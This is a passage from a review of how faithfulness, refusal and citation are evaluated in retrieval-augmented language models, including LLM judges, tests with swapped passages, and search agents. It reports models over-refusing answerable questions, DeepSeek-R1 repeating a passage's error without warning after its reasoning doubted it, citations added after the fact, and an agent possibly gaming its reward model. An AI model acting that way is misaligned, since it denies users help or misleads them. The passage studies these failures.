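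A model can produce this pattern by answering from what it learned in training. In *RAGtifier*, Cofala, Xion and colleagues (2025) had a 10-billion-parameter model answer 100 practice questions without documents. Their judge, using a prompt modelled on the challenge's, rated these answers almost as correct as the best answers written with documents, but gave them the lowest faithfulness scores of any setting.

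The team's results on the day of the challenge suggest that a judge without references may score answers too highly. Their own judge, Gemma-3-27B, had neither the reference answers nor the gold documents, and gave the submitted system 1.91 for correctness and 0.93 for faithfulness. The organisers' judge had both and gave it 1.13 and 0.55. The organisers' judge was also a stronger model, so the missing references may not explain the whole difference.

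### How well judges agree with people

The largest of these comparisons comes from TREC, a series of evaluations supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, collected about 11,000 human judgements on answers from 45 system submissions. Each judgement rated whether the first passage cited by a sentence gave it full, partial or no support. GPT-4o judged the same sentence-passage pairs.

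GPT-4o gave the same label as people working from scratch 56% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, given how often each side used each label, so kappa is roughly 0.33. GPT-4o was also more lenient, labelling 18% of cases as having no support, compared with 35% for people. Yet the two sets of judgements produced similar rankings of the submissions, with a Kendall correlation above 0.79. Averaging over many sentences evens out individual errors, and leniency that benefits every system equally doesn't change their order, so a judge can be good enough to compare systems even if it is unreliable about a particular sentence.

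On other topics, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before they gave their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that increase probably comes from people accepting labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

Human judges also made mistakes. The researchers had a second person reassess 537 of the disagreements. In the cases that the original judge had assessed from scratch, the second judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31% of the time. The original judges had sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle of a passage, or apparently relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes missed an unsupported detail at the end of a sentence. A second language model, Llama-3.1 with 405 billion parameters, agreed with GPT-4o much more often than the second judge did. Two models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that either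 is right.

A sample in which nearly every answer is good can't test a judge properly. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied a system that answers questions from the Danish national encyclopedia. Three people rated 100 answers, and their average faithfulness ratings correlated at 0.59 with those of the judge, Qwen3-32B. The human average was 4.78 out of 5, close to the judge's 4.82. But agreement among the three people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.01, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

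Hussain and Nielbo attribute this to the high ratings, and argue that even perfectly consistent raters would score near zero when almost every rating is the same. This is incorrect, because raters who all picked out the same few bad answers would score 1. The raters agreed that most answers were good but not on which ones were worse. The study supports the judge's overall average but gives little evidence about whether the judge can find an unfaithful answer.

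Newer judges still have this problem. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters scored answers from a policy assistant for students on a scale of 0 to 2. On whether the retrieved text supported the answers, their averages were almost equal, at 1.67 and 1.63, but kappa was only 0.40. On correctness, GPT-5.4 gave higher scores, averaging 1.44 against the human raters' 1.24, and kappa was 0.14.

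*EJAI* (2026) tests language models as judges of claims from a system that answers questions about data centres and environmental justice. Two people labelled each of 185 claims, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-6 Astra. GPT-4o had higher raw agreement with the human labels. The last column below is calculated from the published figures, which are consistent with comparing each verdict with both human labels.

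| Judge | Claims marked unsupported | Agreement with human labels | Share of human "unsupported" labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 90.0% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 85.1% | 43% |
| The other human rater | 9.5% | 88.6% | 40% |

People marked only 9.5% of the claims as unsupported, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them 90.5% of the time, more often than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o missed most of the claims that people marked as unsupported. GPT-6 Astra found about as many of them as a second person would, though it also flagged more claims that people had accepted. These detection rates are rough because there were only 35 "unsupported" labels, but they rank the two judges in the opposite order from raw agreement. The researchers report both judges' scores and don't treat either as definitive.

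The tests in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* avoid some of these weaknesses. The researchers labelled 540 outputs, a sample balanced between high and low faithfulness scores, and revised the prompt until the judge's verdicts matched their labels more closely. They then checked the finished prompt on 108 further outputs. Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with the human labels on both sets, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. The researchers chose Kimi K3 for the full study because it had the best balance of agreement and cost.

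## Changing the passages to test refusal, reliance and citation

Suppose a passage gives Berlin as the capital of Germany, and a model with that passage in its prompt answers "Berlin". The answer is correct and the passage supports it, so both word counts and LLM judges should give it full marks. But the model would almost certainly have answered "Berlin" without the passage, so comparing the answer with the passage more carefully can't show whether the model read the answer or remembered it.

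Changing the passage while keeping the question the same can help show whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's memory, since only an answer from the passage should change. Researchers have tried removing the answer from the passage, replacing it with a false one, and copying some of the answer's words into a passage where they don't belong.

### An irrelevant passage

To remove the answer, Adlakha and colleagues used the passage their retriever ranked 1,001st. Such a passage is unlikely to contain the answer but may still be on a related subject. For example, a question about a Tom Cruise film might come with a passage about an unrelated Korean film. A passage picked at random would probably be easier to reject.

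At first the instruction only asked the models to answer the question using the passages, and Flan-T5 and Alpaca never declined. The team therefore told the models to reply "I don't know" if the answer was not in the passages and did not follow from them, and counted the replies that contained this phrase or a similar one. A model could do well on this test by declining every question, so they also ran the new instruction with the gold passage, where declining is normally a mistake. The table gives the percentage of replies in which the model declined to answer.

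| Model | Natural Questions, irrelevant | Natural Questions, gold | HotpotQA, irrelevant | HotpotQA, gold | TopiOCQA, irrelevant | TopiOCQA, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 92.0 | 24.8 | 77.1 | 1.6 | 40.8 | 7.7 |
| Alpaca | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.4 | 47.4 | 98.2 | 25.5 | 88.2 | 31.8 |
| Llama-2 | 97.8 | 57.8 | 97.7 | 61.5 | 79.1 | 52.4 |

Alpaca rarely declined any question, so it made few mistakes with gold passages. Of the models, GPT-3.5 declined most often when given an irrelevant passage, but it also declined nearly half of the Natural Questions items that came with a gold passage. Subtracting a model's refusal rate on gold passages from its rate on irrelevant ones shows how well it tells the two apart. On Natural Questions, the difference is 67 points for Flan-T5, 51 for GPT-3.5 and 40 for Llama-2. Flan-T5 is also slightly ahead of GPT-3.5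 on HotpotQA, but far behind it on TopiOCQA, the only one of the three datasets that was not in Flan-T5's training data.

Some refusals with gold passages may have been correct, since the annotators had found a few of those passages irrelevant. But irrelevant passages are unlikely to be the main reason GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 refused so often on HotpotQA. Given the same gold passages, they refused 25.5% and 61.5% of the time, while Flan-T5 refused only 1.6% of the time.

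A faithfulness score alone can hide unnecessary refusals. When the team used the new instruction with ordinary retrieved passages, GPT-3.5's K-Precision on Natural Questions rose from 81.50 to 96.27, but its recall fell from 57.98 to 34.10. The model declined to answer 39% of the time even when the retrieved passages included the gold one, up from 2%. Part of the gain in K-Precision came from the scoring rule, which treated "I don't know" as an extra retrieved passage, so a model that refused every question would have scored 100.

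Refusals can't explain the whole rise, though. A plain refusal scores about zero on recall, so GPT-3.5 must have answered at least 34% of the questions to average 34.10. Even if it refused all the others, the answers it did give must have averaged about 89 on K-Precision. It may have kept closer to the passages or answered only the questions with the clearest passages.

Llama-2 also began declining to answer, but its K-Precision fell from 83.26 to 76.46. The team found that it often explained its refusals in words that were not in the passages. Refusing therefore lowered its score, although it had raised the other model's.

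### How newer models decline

Many newer models make the opposite mistake and answer too readily. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search a copy of the game's wiki from 31 March 2025, which contains the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 concern material from pages created later. The models could also use what they remembered from training, so declining was right only if neither source held the answer.

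With five retrieved passages, the models declined to answer 56.4% of the unanswerable questions on average. The researchers tested 40 configurations, running some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. All but one configuration attempted at least 92% of the answerable questions. Neither newer nor larger models were significantly better at declining.

Without retrieval, the models responded that they lacked the answer only 17.1% of the time, so even passages that don't contain the answer seem to help a model recognize that it lacks one. Letting the models request up to two more rounds of retrieval lowered the rate from its one-round level to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B rightly declined a question about the game's Sulfur Cube, then searched again and based an answer on a passage about Magma Cubes.

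Some replies denied the premise of the question instead of refusing to answer. Asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the game has no such item, although it first appeared on the wiki in July 2025. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro count this as a failure, since an item missing from old pages may exist now. Such replies made up 13.8% of responses to the unanswerable questions after a single search. Counting them as refusals would raise the average abstention rate from 56% to about 70%.

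A model's refusal rate also depends on the prompt and the set of questions. The benchmark *RefusalBench* (2025) starts from questions that all the leading models under test answered correctly, then alters the question or passage so that the model should decline. Its prompt tells models to use only the supplied text. When the *DeclineCraft* team tried that prompt on the Minecraft questions, models declined many that they could have answered. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had an over-abstention rate of 12%, whereas Qwen3-235B with reasoning switched on declined only about 1% of the answerable Minecraft questions.

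Training a model to abstain has a similar drawback. Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned for this purpose, recognised 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7% before fine-tuning. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

### A false passage

An irrelevant passage tests whether a model can detect that the answer is missing. If a model repeats a false answer from a passage, that is stronger evidence that it is using the passage, because it is unlikely to produce the same false answer from memory. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, ran this test on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Adlakha is the third author, and the test uses the earlier study's measures.

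The team took 100 questions from Natural Questions and had GPT-4o-mini write a passage with a false answer for each, along with an irrelevant passage. When given the passage with the false answer, R1 repeated that answer 78% of the time. With a true passage, it gave the true answer 70% of the time, and with an irrelevant one it replied "I don't know" 94% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write out its reasoning as R1 does, scored within a point of R1 on all three.

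The gap between 78% and 70% is small for a sample of 100, and GPT-4o-mini may have stated its invented answers more plainly than Wikipedia states the true ones, so the gap doesn't mean that R1 preferred false passages. The 78% is more informative because the 70% may include answers from memory. In the remaining 22%, R1 may have relied on memory, declined to answer, or worded the false answer differently, and recall can't distinguish between these.

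In one case, the passage stated that the Arctic Circle crosses Norway at Oslo. R1's reasoning noted that Oslo lies at about 60° north, far south of the circle at 66°33′, and that the passage probably contained an error. R1 still answered Oslo because the question was based on the passage, and its final answer included no warning.

That answer is completely faithful to the passage, but it is false. It would score 1 on K-Precision, and a careful judge of faithfulness should accept it. A high faithfulness score is therefore a reason to trust an answer only to the extent that the passages are trustworthy. The study's definition also discourages a useful reply. If R1 had added that Oslo is too far south, the warning would have counted as unsupported because Oslo's latitude wasn't in the passage.

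Other researchers want a model to reject a false passage. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaces the correct answer in a gold passage with a plausible false one and counts only abstention as correct. Small models instructed to abstain did not do so reliably. But a model has to use its own knowledge to detect a well-made substitution, and a strict faithfulness test requires it to ignore that knowledge. If the false answer is "Oslo", a model that replies "Oslo" passes the faithfulness test but fails the abstention test. A developer has to decide which behaviour the application needs, and this may differ between a contract search and a medical adviser.

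### A planted phrase

Many RAG systems attach a citation to each statement, which raises a narrower question: did the cited document lead the model to make that statement? Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The cited document is one of those that the system retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
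3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

They list Adlakha's study among earlier work on the second condition. They are concerned about a model that answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite, which they call post-rationalization. In the Berlin example, a reader who checked such a model's citation would find it correct.

The word "faithfulness" has two meanings in this literature. Adlakha and colleagues call an answer faithful if the passages support it, wherever the model got it. Wallat and colleagues also require that the model relied on the document. A 2022 paper by Madsen, Meade, Adlakha and Reddy had already used the word in a causal sense, for methods that pick out the words most important to a model's prediction. To test a method, the researchers masked the words it picked and retrained the model. If those words mattered, performance should have dropped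 more than it did after masking random words.

Wallat and colleagues tested causal reliance indirectly. If a citation reflects causal reliance, adding irrelevant material shouldn't change it as long as the answer stays the same. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations, on Natural Questions. After the model answered, they took a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again.

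When the phrase was in a random document, Command R+ cited that document in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents the model had identified as relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. The 12% is 116 of 936 cases, excluding about 400 in which the phrase didn't reappear in the new answer.

The experiment covers one model and one dataset, and a lack of reliance has to be inferred from misplaced citations. Command R+ might have read the answer in the right document and then matched words when it added the citation, so a wrong citation doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. The model can also cite several documents for one phrase, so it may sometimes have cited the altered document alongside the original. The abstract presents the 57% as a share of citations that lack faithfulness, but the figure measures how often a planted phrase attracted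 a citation. The rate of unfaithfulness among the model's ordinary citations could be very different.

### A repetition with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four datasets. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted phrase could attract a citation only by displacing another. They also measured how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway:

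$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cited} \mid \text{phrase planted}) - P(\text{cited} \mid \text{phrase absent}).$$

For passages that were retrieved but not cited, the second term is zero, because removing the phrase restores the original prompt and the model was set to give the same output each time. The attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. For passages taken from a different question, the rate on Natural Questions was 10.8%, close to the 12% for Command R+. The studies differ widely on relevant passages, for which the earlier figure was 57%. The rule of one citation per sentence may explain some of this difference, but the models and the choice of phrases also differed.

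The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. On Natural Questions, the researchers had selected such passages, so the unaltered passage was cited in all 69 cases. The new answer cited the altered passage somewhere in 58 of the 69, or 84%, which is therefore less alarming than it looks. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, the figure was 9 of 69, or 13%. Wallat and colleagues looked for citations attached to the chosen phrase, so this problem may not affect their 55%, but they had no control run to confirm it.

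Neither study establishes why the citations move. In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model cites an article about Heath Ledger for the statement that Ledger played the Joker. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon that mentions the Joker, the citation moved there. The altered passage comes close to making the claim, so the model could have been following its instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but haven't checked by hand how often it applies. The model's behaviour alone may not be enough to explain why the citations move, and *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses the definition from Wallat and colleagues to study how citations arise inside the model.

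### Search agents

A search agent decides what to look up, reads the results and may search again before it answers. Developers often train such agents by rewarding correct final answers, and that reward doesn't depend on honest citation. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents trained from the same Qwen model and found no improvement in their citations. One agent, R-Search, was three percentage points worse on one dataset. The study could reliably detect changes of about seven points, so it could have missed smaller ones. Khan and Bhuyan also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

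In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked whether each of a search agent's queries followed from the reasoning before it, whether the next piece of reasoning used the search results, and whether the answer followed from the final reasoning. The agents did worst on the second check. On HotpotQA, Search-R1's answer was an exact match for the reference answer 43.3% of the time, and a Claude model judged that Search-R1's reasoning made proper use of the results in 56.4% of cases. Another agent, DeSA-7B, had almost the same accuracy, 42.4%, but was judged to make proper use of the results in only 16.0% of cases.

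These checks also compare texts. They count reasoning as faithful if it agrees with the search results, even if the model could have answered without them. The scores therefore measure whether the written steps support one another, not whether the search results caused the model to give its answer.

The team also retrained Search-R1 with a small reward for reasoning that used the search results. Averaged over seven datasets, its faithfulness score for this reasoning rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and its exact-match accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied the reward from the start of training instead of phasing it in, the faithfulness score reached 0.766, but accuracy was only 43.3%. The model that supplied the reward during training also scored the finished agent, so part of the gain in faithfulness may come from the agent learning what that model scores highly.
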